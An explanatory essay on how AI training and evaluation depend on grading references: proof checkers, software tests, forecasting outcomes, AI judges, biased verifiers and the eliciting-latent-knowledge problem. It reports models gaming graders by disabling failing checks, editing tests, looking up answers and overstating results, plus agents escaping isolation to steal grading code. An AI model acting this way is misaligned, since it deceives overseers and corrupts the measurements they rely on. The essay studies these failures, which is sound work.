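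The researchers did not test decoupled approval, and it seems unlikely to help. It cancels corruption that an action adds to ratings given at the same moment, but here every rating is deserved. Drawing a separate answer for rating wouldn't change much, since it would come from the same model and have the same link between quality and the word. To break the link, the raters would need answers in which quality and the word vary independently, perhaps from other authors. When the researchers made the two kinds of answer about equally good, the amplification disappeared.

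Even a sound grader isn't enough if it can only choose among the answers the model produces. Hahm and colleagues used four reward models that were trained on other data and, all else being equal, gave higher scores to answers without the word "AI". Picking the highest-scoring of up to 16 answers still made the word more common, because the good answers were the ones that contained it. Full training with such a grader might do better if the model sometimes wrote a good answer without the word, but Hahm and colleagues used these graders only to pick answers.

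The remedies they did test made the word less frequent but also limited how much the answers improved. Collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model suppressed the word by the fifth round, but the answers improved more slowly. With two reward models designed to resist irrelevant features, the word appeared in about 60% or 70% of answers. The models trained with these beat the original model in only about two-thirds of comparisons, while a model trained with a reward model that allowed the word in every answer won more than 90%.

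Hahm and colleagues built the link between quality and the word on purpose, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such links. It might not take many pairs with this link to have an effect, since when they mixed such pairs into an ordinary set of human preferences, 5% was enough to amplify the word about as much as before.

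## Grading by proof checkers, tests and real events

When a program can check a model's answers, developers can use it instead of human raters. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks the model's output against something the model did not write, such as an answer key, a set of software tests or the rules of logic, and rewards the model based on the result. A correct answer earns the same reward whether or not it flatters anyone. Similar programs grade finished models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models.

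These grades depend on what the model can still reach, and on how much of the task the reference covers.

| Grader | What stays fixed | What the system may still reach | What a good score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The rules of logic, and the theorem if somebody else states it | Definitions it writes itself, faults in the checker | Whether this is the theorem people meant |
| Software tests | The expected results for chosen inputs | Published solutions, the tests themselves | Behaviour on all other inputs |
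| Real events | What happened | Leaked answers | The reasoning behind the forecast |
| AI judge | The judge's instructions | Most of what the judge reads | Facts that the text does not contain |

### Checking a proof step by step

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. A person or an AI system can look for a proof by any method, but the result has to be a formal expression in which every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A small program called the *kernel* checks each step. For example, if a step derives *Q* from *P* and "*P* implies *Q*", the kernel checks that the proof has already established both, and that the *P* in one matches the *P* in the other. It rejects the proof if any step fits no rule. Lean's developers stress in their slides that the trusted kernel is small and that other programs can check an exported proof independently.

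This makes the kernel a good grader for an untrusted system. The author's confidence, reputation and explanations don't affect the verdict, and the kernel accepts a valid proof even if it was found by a lucky guess.

In August 2026, AI agents gave the method its largest test up to then by proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took experts months to check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running the company's Claude model wrote a complete proof of 13 million lines in Lean in 11 days.

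People wrote only one line of that Lean code, the statement of the theorem. The agents chose the 29,511 theorems that lead up to it. They could not make the job easier by choosing convenient ones, because the final statement was fixed and every intermediate theorem also needed a proof. A false intermediate statement could only waste their time, so the agents usually checked one another's statements before working on them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that this caught several false ones early. On the last day, an agent found a counterexample to a lemma by computing a case that another agent had only argued about when reviewing it.

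When the agents' platform marked the theorem proved, one agent told the team that the honest description was still "pending the independent re-check". The platform had compiled each proof separately, against only the statements that proof relied on. The team then recompiled everything as a single project, which would have failed if the proof had left a gap or used any assumption beyond Lean's three standard axioms. An outside tool called comparator then confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the required statement, which, according to the tool's documentation from Lean, it takes from a separate file along with a list of permitted axioms. Another outside tool, nanoda, a second kernel that other programmers wrote independently, accepted every step.

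### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes its statement, but it can't check that the statement matches what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as well-formed. It lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so setting all three to 0 gives the counterexample 0 + 0 = 0.

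That slip is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement, so the mistake comes to light. A slip that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author accidentally adds the condition that *c* is smaller than *a*. Then *c*ⁿ is smaller than *a*ⁿ, so it can't equal *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ, and the proof takes one line. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but the file still labels the result as Fermat's theorem.

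Anyone who knows Lean can read the statement of Fermat's theorem and spot such a condition. Other theorems need far more reading. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by some 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce the Lean proof, which is 43.1 million lines long. According to Buzzard's post, the final statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library of Lean code, including definitions of all 26 "sporadic" groups, which belong to no infinite family. Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully. He thinks that by far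 the strongest evidence that they are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem.

This evidence rules out only some errors in the definitions. If the definition of a sporadic group described some other group by mistake, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But if a definition were so loose that it admitted groups that don't belong on the list, the theorem would be easier to prove and the proof would still be valid. People still have to read the 5,600 lines to check for definitions that are too loose, though this is much less work than reading the proof.

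The kernel required Axiom's agents to supply every step, a stricter standard than earlier readers had applied to the published literature. This exposed typographical errors, wrong table entries and missing assumptions. Most were minor, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. According to Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they avoided the problem by taking an alternative route.

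Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared parts of the Lean code with the papers behind it. Asher used pairs of AI agents, one to report differences and the other to challenge the report. Some of the intermediate theorems cover only the special cases that the proof needs, but the comparison did not establish an error in either the papers or the code.

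A formal proof can also be sound but prove less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Buzzard's post, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main result. For one paper, on a conjecture open since 1960, the code proves a corollary instead. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the main result, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume it did.

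Even when the theorem is the right one, the check covers only the formal proof, not the one written for people. An AI system that translates a written proof into Lean succeeds if the kernel accepts the result, so it can repair or replace a faulty argument along the way. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to its written proof. They also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in every case. A mathematician can still read one particular statement and confirm that it is the right one, which is enough to trust the theorem, though not the written argument.

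### Faults in the checker and costs it does not count

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, which Lean accepted because of a fault in its kernel. The developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report that isolated the fault, according to their account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The fault also got past comparator, according to release notes from Lean (2026). The second kernel did not share it, but Kumar showed that a single file could exploit this fault together with an unrelated one in the second kernel. A second independent checker therefore adds much protection against accidents, but less against an author who looks for faults in both checkers.

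Users can also trust more software than they realize. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines that Lean accepted as a valid proof of the theorem. The kernel was sound, but the lines used an option that also relies on Lean's compiler, which gave a different result from Lean's logic on one obscure operation. A list of the proof's axioms showed an extra one. The comparator tool is meant to catch this by rejecting any axiom that the problem setter did not permit.

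The kernel does not check whether a proof is useful to people. When asked to assess its own Fermat proof, Claude noted that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat another word for word. Moving to a newer version of Lean required changes to 26% of the main proof files. The agents' goal did not penalize duplication or fragility, so the proof has a lot of both.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

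Most work people want from AI systems has no formal proof, and software developers rely on tests instead. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A program that gives wrong results on 1% of all inputs has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of passing 100 tests drawn at random, and a 0.7% chance of passing 500. That calculation holds only if the program's author doesn't know the test inputs. An author who knows them can store the expected outputs, and the program will pass every test even if it fails on all other inputs.

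The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, used an AI tool to search its own evaluation records for such cases, and people confirmed the successful ones. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that undermines the measurement, regardless of the model's intentions. The rates below are lower bounds on the share of records with a success due to cheating.

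| Benchmark | The task | What some models did instead | Share of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a secret string by solving a hacking puzzle | Looked up the string or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair a real fault in open-source software | Looked up a later version with the repair | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | The same | Disabled the check that was failing | 0.2% |
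| CVE-Bench, internal version | Attack a server through a particular weakness | Crashed the server by another method | 4.8% |

In one of these records, a program stopped with an error whenever certain keys and values overlapped. The task description suggested removing the duplicates. OpenAI's o4-mini instead turned off the line that raised the error, and the tests passed. The model did not change the tests, which served as the reference, but they covered too little of what the users wanted.

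Five models also tried to change the tests, editing test files to alter expected outputs, silence errors or skip the tests that failed. CAISI found that none of these edits worked, because the scoring system restores the original files before grading. Some models likewise removed the protections from a practice copy of the server they were supposed to attack, which did not affect the real one. Restoring files is an easy and complete remedy for one kind of tampering, but it doesn't stop a model from looking up the answer, and evaluators can't easily cut off the internet when a task requires downloading software. NIST's *Background* reports that when the company Scale AI blocked models from a site that hosts many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%.

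CAISI's records come from models that were current in 2025. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model, the rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These figures do not show that cheating has become more common since CAISI's search, because AISI counted any action that broke the rules or went beyond the task to take a shortcut, while CAISI's table counts only successes.

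It is also unclear whether better models cheat more. CyberScoop reports that the institute found no link between cheating and capability, and suspects the methods used in training. But in an experiment cited by NIST, more capable models generally cheated more. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly, so any pass was a sign of cheating. Ordinary benchmarks may hide this difference because more capable models can solve most of the tasks without cheating.

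Rates of this size matter more in training than in evaluation. In the training step described earlier, a model attempts the same problem sixteen times and the update favours attempts that score above the average. If each attempt has an independent 12% chance of taking a shortcut, 87% of these groups of sixteen contain at least one shortcut. When the shortcut works and honest attempts fail, the update makes the shortcut more likely. The tests themselves can also be wrong. R&D World reports that OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified after finding flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited.

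### Agents that reached the grading code

Evaluators usually keep the grader on a separate machine or behind some other barrier, and assume that the barrier holds. It failed at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents that should have been isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. As far as METR could tell, the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers.

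According to OpenAI's own account, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), five agents built on the work of others on July 19 to run commands on OpenAI's research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

An agent that has read the grading code can try to satisfy the code instead of doing the task, as a programmer who knows the test inputs can. Changing the settings goes further, because it lets the agents influence how they are evaluated. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It shows that a grader's isolation depends on particular computers and can fail during a run, so a score can be trusted only as far as there is evidence that the isolation held while the system was earning it.

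### Questions that events will answer

No amount of access to a company's computers lets a model change who won last year's election. This makes events attractive as a reference. A forecaster states a probability *p* that something will happen, and a program later compares it with the outcome *o*, which is 1 if it happened and 0 if not. A common penalty is the *Brier score*, (*p* − *o*)². If the true probability is *q*, the expected penalty is

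*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the forecaster does best by setting *p* = *q*. Exaggeration and excessive caution both worsen the average score. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

A single event is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, though. Suppose the true probability is 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.01 on average, but on any one question it is either 0.07 better or 0.13 worse. The average advantage reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions. A model may need thousands of questions to learn from, and waiting for them is impractical if each takes months to resolve.

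Researchers avoid the wait for outcomes by training a model on events that have already happened but that it has not yet learned about. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. It matched OpenAI's much stronger o1 model on accuracy, with a Brier score of about 0.19, and was better calibrated, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events occurred. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had a program write questions from news articles, which gives a much larger supply. Their 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger commercial models on events from May to August 2025.

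A model cannot influence past events, but its designers have to keep the answers from it. Chandak and colleagues let their model consult only a stored archive of news, because a live search can turn up pages written after the event. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that answers leak in many ways, including through search results that ignore a date limit and through the choice of questions. For instance, if a program writes its questions from the news, a question about whether an obscure minister will resign is a hint that the minister did.

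A few leaks are enough to distort the results. If a forecaster that averages 0.20 without leaks finds leaked answers to 5% of the questions, its average score improves from 0.20 to 0.19. Correcting a ten-percentage-point error in every forecast would improve the score by the same amount. Training would reward both equally, and finding leaks may well be easier to learn.

Live questions avoid leaks, but they can't be graded until the outcome is known. A forecast can also change the outcome if people act on it, which can't happen with past events. Both kinds of question grade only the probabilities, so a model can score well even if its reasons are wrong or made up afterwards.

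### Letting the system judge its own work

The cheapest and fastest way to grade an open-ended task is to have the system that did it grade its own work, but that grade can be far from the truth. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, describes two models that tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but the models overstated their results in their write-ups. Anyone who read only the write-ups would have thought the models were much closer to doing this research themselves.

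Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, measured what happens when such claims decide what the agent does next. Their agent edited a website to increase sign-ups, in runs of six rounds. After each round, a *gate* either accepted the change or restored the previous version. Simulated visitors produced a sign-up count that depended only on features of the site, such as its size and the number of steps to register. Park and Choi varied the gate and kept the agent and task the same.

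One gate relied on the agent's own report. Another was a stronger model that read the whole site, the latest changes and its own past verdicts. It was instructed to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions. The outside gate used the sign-up count. Each gate had three runs, and the site started with about 33 sign-ups.

| Gate | Share of harmful changes accepted | Share of real improvements accepted | Best sign-up count reached | Final sign-up count |
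|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 100% | 100% | 95 | 77 |
| A stronger AI judge | 40% | 63% | 100 | 87 |
| The sign-up count | 0% | 100% | 113 | 113 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but there was none in 56% of them. In one run where it judged its own changes, it raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 in three rounds by removing obstacles and rewriting the page. In the next three rounds it added testimonials and similar features, as standard advice recommends, and sign-ups fell to 91, but it reported an improvement in all six rounds.

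The judge was more critical, but 44% of the changes it accepted still did harm. It approved a new banner with a list of benefits as a clean change, and sign-ups fell by 23. It could calculate the page's new size but could not determine how much visitors minded it. When Park and Choi gave the agent a task with five requirements that anyone could verify by reading the page, the same judge accepted no useless changes. The agent's own reports were as uninformative as before.

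The zero in the last row is guaranteed, because that gate accepted only changes that raised the count. The experiment is small, and the simulated visitors follow a formula that Park and Choi made up. A judge may know more about real customers than about a formula, so the gap could be narrower in practice. Still, even a better judge probably couldn't recover information that isn't in the text. A further trial suggests that the agent needed little information from the outside measurement. When the gate returned only "accepted" or "rejected", without the numbers, the final count averaged 110 instead of 113.

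The outside gate could also miss problems. The agent once removed the step in which new users confirm their email address, and the gate accepted the change because sign-ups rose. The judge had objected to such a change because it would only add unverified sign-ups.

Park and Choi tested the agent's isolation. They put a secret string on the sign-up counter's network, and before every run they confirmed that their own computer could fetch it and the agent could not. They then searched the agent's output for the string in every round and never found it.

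An AI judge's errors do more damage when another program optimises for the judge's scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of commercial use in which one model rewrote another's instructions, mostly for reviewing contracts, and kept the versions that an AI judge scored highest. The paper lists eleven ways in which the scores went wrong. In one, the optimiser identified phrases that the judge scored highly and instructed the reviewing model to put them into every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, with no change in how well the model found defects.

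In another case, the judge rated software quality from 1 to 5. The optimiser replaced the judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the surrounding program filled in a 3 each time. Human ratings clustered closer to 3 than to the judge's erratic 4s and 5s, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder as the best version so far.

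Wahi's team tried to improve this judge by rewriting its guide, but four rounds of stricter definitions and rules did not make it match the reference ratings more often. Making the judge write its reasons before its rating, instead of after, raised the match rate from 42.6% to 51.9%. Most of the reference ratings came from another AI model that the team had tuned to human ratings, an arrangement that Wahi admits the paper argues against.

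Wahi would keep AI judges, because no other grader can assess free-form text at scale, but would not let them make the final decision. In the redesigned system, fixed mechanical checks can override the judge, but not the reverse, and the model that proposes a change cannot apply it. The checks and the tests that followed blocked or reversed 13 changes in about fifty rounds, including one that would have cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

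In early runs, agents found stored results from previous evaluations and copied the expected answers, scoring 47 out of 47 on a set of contract cases. Without access to the files, they scored 68.1%. The team noticed the copying because the expected answer to one case was wrong. It treated an ordinary full stop as a fatal breach of contract, an answer no honest reviewer would give. The most useful check came from this mistake. Wahi now plants an impossible case in every set and treats a perfect score as a reason to look for a leak.

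## References that cannot be influenced but are wrong

The answer key that treated a full stop as a fatal breach of contract was wrong before any agent saw it. Isolating a reference prevents the graded system from corrupting it, but doesn't correct mistakes that people have already made in it. A system that follows such a reference more closely reproduces its mistakes more exactly, as it would with a biased sensor.

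### A mirror polished to the wrong template

The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit on April 24, 1990, and within two months its operators found that they could not focus it. It should have concentrated 70% of a star's light within 0.1 arcseconds of the centre of the image (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), but that share of the light was spread over a radius of 0.7 arcseconds. *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), by a NASA investigating board, traced the blur to the telescope's 2.4-metre-wide main mirror, which the Perkin-Elmer Corporation had finished polishing in 1981.

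Polishing a telescope mirror is a feedback loop. Technicians reflect light from the surface, compare the result with a template, polish away some of the difference, and test again. Perkin-Elmer's template came from a *reflective null corrector*, a device with two small mirrors and a lens. The telescope mirror could not affect this device. The finished mirror matched the template to within 0.014 wavelengths of the test light, better than the contract required, but its true error was about 0.4 wavelengths, nearly thirty times as large.

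The lens in the null corrector was 1.3 mm too far from one of the small mirrors, although the device's spacings had to be accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre. The records that would explain the error are missing, but the board reproduced the most likely cause in the laboratory. Technicians set the spacing by reflecting a beam from the polished end of a metal rod. A cap over the end had a small hole to centre the beam and a coating to prevent reflections. Some of the coating had broken away beside the hole, so the beam probably reflected from the cap instead of the rod. The lens could not move far enough to match the false reading, so the technicians added spacers to make up the difference.

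Eastman Kodak had meanwhile made a backup mirror using two templates of its own. The backup mirror also matched its templates to within 0.014 wavelengths, and the board had every reason to believe that its shape was correct. Both mirrors matched their own templates equally well, and NASA chose the one with the wrong shape.

Perkin-Elmer had two other instruments that showed the error. One, the inverse null corrector, imitated the reflection from a perfect mirror, so it could test the template. The other, a null corrector made only of lenses, revealed the fault in the finished mirror. The company blamed both readings on the instruments because it regarded the reflective device as "certified" and the others as "uncertified", terms that nobody had defined. The board later found that the inverse corrector was accurate to 0.14 wavelengths and the lens-only corrector to 0.02. Perkin-Elmer had considered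 neither precise enough to guide the final polishing, but either could detect an error of 0.4 wavelengths.

### A kilogram that was right by definition

The Hubble template could be called wrong because there was a correct shape to compare it with. Until May 20, 2019, the kilogram had no such outside standard, because it was defined as the mass of one piece of platinum-iridium alloy, the International Prototype. NIST's *Kilogram* points out that the prototype's mass was therefore always exactly 1 kg, even if it gained or lost material.

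Metrologists could check the prototype kilogram for changes in mass only by comparing it with its copies, which they did in three rounds between 1899 and 1992 and again in 2014. Over a century, the official copies had gained about 50 micrograms on average relative to the prototype. The copies might have grown heavier, or the prototype lighter, and NIST thinks a combination is most likely. More weighings of the same objects could not have shown which had changed. If the prototype and its copies had all lost the same amount of mass, the comparisons would have shown no change.

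The new definition of the kilogram fixes the value of the Planck constant. Some institutes apply it with a Kibble balance, which compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force that depends on the constant. Others add up the masses of the atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere. The new reference cannot drift, but the apparatus used to measure a metal object against it can still be wrong. Errors are therefore now more likely to be in the measurement than in the reference, and institutes can look for them by comparing methods that have little in common.

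Methods for realizing the kilogram do not yet agree well enough for each institute to rely on its own. *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2026), from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), describes a comparison among ten institutes that ended in December 2025. For now, institutes all use a consensus value, which BIPM calculates as the plain average of three reference values. Since March 1, 2026, institutes have had to lower mass values traced to the old prototype by 12 micrograms, with an uncertainty of 20 micrograms.

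The new definition also let metrologists weigh the prototype that had defined the old kilogram. BIPM (2023) put it at 7 micrograms less than a kilogram, again with an uncertainty of 20 micrograms, so the difference might be zero. This result doesn't show whether the prototype changed during the previous century, because scientists had measured the Planck constant in terms of the old kilogram before fixing the constant's value. The new unit therefore started at the size the old one had at that time.

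### Retraining towards a verifier's errors

AI developers often have a model write its own training examples, discard those that a verifier rejects, and retrain the model on the rest. The verifier may be a person, a program or a stronger model. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) works out where this process leads over many rounds.

In their mathematical model, the task is to estimate a list of *p* numbers, θ\*, from data of the form *y* = *x*·θ\* + noise. The verifier has its own idea of the answer, θ_c, which may be wrong. It accepts an example if

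|*y* − *x*·θ_c| ≤ *r*‖*x*‖ + σ_c,

where *r* sets how tolerant it is and σ_c allows for noise. In each round, the current estimate generates new data, the verifier filters the data, and the survivors alone determine the next estimate. The model cannot change θ_c at any point.

The filter removes more examples on the side away from θ_c, so the survivors lie closer to θ_c on average than the estimate that produced them. Yi and colleagues prove that after *k* rounds

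E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + *p*σ² Σ ρ^(2(*k*−*j*)−1)/*n*_j,

where the sum runs over the rounds *j* from 0 to *k* − 1. Here ρ is a constant between 0 and 1, σ² is the variance of the noise, and *n*_j is the number of accepted examples in round *j* for each of the *p* directions. The first term is what remains of the starting distance from θ_c, and it shrinks every round. The second comes from the randomness of limited samples. If the number of accepted examples grows without limit, both terms vanish and the model converges to θ_c, including all its errors. If the number stays at *n*, the sum approaches ρ/(*n*(1 − ρ²)), so the estimate ends up scattered around θ_c.

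The filter favours the middle of the verifier's accepted range, so a verifier can pull a model away from the true answer even when it would accept that answer. The proof assumes that the true answer lies within this range. A stricter verifier moves the model to the middle faster but doesn't change where it ends up.

Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's centre is 11, and each round halves the model's distance from 11. A model that starts at 6 moves to 8.5, 9.75, 10.4 and 10.7. Its error falls from 4 to 0.25 in two rounds and then rises towards 1. A model that starts at 9.5 ends with twice its original error. In both cases the verifier accepts a growing share of the examples, so its verdicts don't show when the error starts to grow.

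In a simulation of the linear task, Yi and colleagues ran 60 rounds with a biased verifier, and the estimate settled at the verifier's centre. They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on the tenth of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. The generator's distance from real images, on a standard measure, fell to 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits. The verifier in that run was trained on the same 60,000 digits, and with verifiers trained on fewer, progress stopped early or reversed. These results fit the theory, but only the simulation tests the convergence directly, because nobody can write down θ_c for an image generator.

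The theorem assumes tidily arranged data, a single correct answer, and retraining on filtered output alone. Other researchers have found that mixing in real data stabilises this kind of retraining, and a steady supply of it would probably keep a model from moving all the way to θ_c.

### A camera that shows a diamond

NASA could eventually examine the null corrector, and metrologists could build a better balance. Developers may have no such option if a model has information about something they can't observe. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that picks actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The model may represent the tampering internally even though the footage doesn't show it,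 and the problem is to train the model to report this latent information, meaning information hidden from the people who ask.

The standard example is a diamond in a vault with a camera. Developers train a model to say whether the diamond is still there and grade its answers by what they conclude from the footage.

| What happens | Camera shows | Developers conclude | Truthful answer | Answer that predicts the developers |
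|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | Still there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty stand | Gone | No | No |
| A thief covers the camera with a picture of the diamond, then takes it | Diamond | Still there | No | Yes |

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) uses the original names for the two kinds of model. A *direct translator* reports what it internally represents, and a *human simulator* reports what a person would infer from the limited evidence. Both models get perfect scores if training includes only the first two situations. If it also includes the third, the developers mark the truthful answer wrong, and training favours the simulator.

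The developers could stage thefts with a covered camera, so that they know the right answer. This would penalise a model that considers only the footage. But a model that predicts what the developers will conclude from everything they know, including that they staged the theft, would still get a perfect score. It would then give the wrong answer at the first real theft with a covered camera. Developers can stage only the tricks they have thought of, and *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* says that the predictor "knows what signs to look for, and humans do not".

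### What the impossibility result proves

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems. They start from these premises:

1. The world consists of variables linked by cause and effect. The developers observe some of them, and the rest are latent.
2. A question names one variable, and an answer names one value for it.
3. The model has beliefs about the world, which assign a probability to each value. An answer is *honest* if it is the value the model considers most probable, and *truthful* if it is correct.
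4. An evaluator gives 1 point if the answer matches its own best guess and 0 otherwise. It cannot use anything that the developers don't observe.
5. The trained model is as good as its information allows at earning points, in every situation that training covers.
6. The training method is indifferent between models that meet this standard, so it may produce any of them.

Two football referees illustrate the third premise. The first makes offside calls by relying on assistants who are right 99% of the time. When they are wrong and he repeats their call, he is honest but not truthful. The second has assistants who are always right, but he believes they have taken bribes, so he overrules them and disallows a good goal. His call is also honest but untruthful, though the fault lies in his beliefs rather than his information.

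Suppose an infallible video review checks every decision after the match, and the referee earns a reward for each correct one. The referee then does best by making the call that seems most likely to be right, so rewarding the truth also rewards honesty. Friedl and colleagues prove that for a capable enough model with enough information, the honest answers and the true answers are the same.

Their first negative theorem concerns an evaluator that makes predictable mistakes during training. Suppose the video review tends to show attackers on one wing as offside. The referee is 70% sure that a player is onside but thinks there is an 80% chance that the review will say offside. An honest call of onside then has a 20% chance of matching the review, while a dishonest call of offside has an 80% chance. Under the theorem's premises, every fully capable model learns to make the dishonest call. Random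 mistakes do less harm. If the review were otherwise accurate but reversed one verdict in ten at random, the honest call would match it 66% of the time, still more often than the dishonest one.

The second theorem, the impossibility result, applies even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, as long as it would make one in some situation outside training. Because the evaluator is always right during training, a model that matches the evaluator in every situation gives the same answers there as an honest model and scores just as well. By the sixth premise, the training method may produce either model. The two differ only in situations outside training where the evaluator is wrong.

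The proof rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't show that dishonesty is likely, since it gives no probability for the bad outcome. Friedl and colleagues derive it from a more general result about any two goals that training cannot separate. The practical risk depends on which of the two models real training tends to find. One reason for hope is that neural networks tend to learn simple rules first, and reporting what a model already represents may be simpler than working out what people will believe. Harris and colleagues cite experiments in which strong models trained on a weaker model's answers corrected some, but not all, of its mistakes. They also point out that bad habits, such as agreeing with the user, can be simple too.

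The sixth premise is the most promising to give up. A method that could inspect a model's internal workings might rate the honest model above the simulator even though their answers are identical, and Friedl and colleagues suggest this as a research direction. The inspection tool would be another reference, and it would have to be right about cases nobody can check by other means.

Relaxing other assumptions would probably make the problem harder. The theorems assume that the model and the developers divide the world into the same variables. A very capable model might not, and it's unclear what an honest answer would be about something with no counterpart in the model's picture of the world. The theorems also assume that the evaluator has a correct general understanding of the world and lacks only observations, an assumption Friedl and colleagues call overly optimistic. The theorems don't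 cover questions about causes or answers in the form of probabilities. The first theorem also requires that an answer affect nothing except the reward, which fails if the answer sets off an alarm. Friedl and colleagues' framework isn't limited to agents, and they say the results also cover Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI.

Harris and colleagues tested a way to make use of a faulty evaluator. Each training prompt describes the evaluator's faults, and when people later use the model, the prompt describes an evaluator without them. In one experiment, a small model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition was correct, and part of the reward was for agreeing with wrong answers. Accuracy was 73.8% with the descriptions and 51.5% without them, although in three of the nine training runs the model failed to learn the connection. In another experiment, the training articles were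 politically slanted. The descriptions raised the share of even-handed answers from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the original model, which had not been trained on the slanted articles, scored 82.0%. The method requires developers to describe how their evaluator goes wrong, which the researchers could do because they had designed the faults themselves.

### Independent references

Checking a reference against others works only if they don't share its errors. Suppose *n* judges make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the judges' average is then (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n* times that of one judge, so the panel is worth

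*n*_eff = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never bring the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

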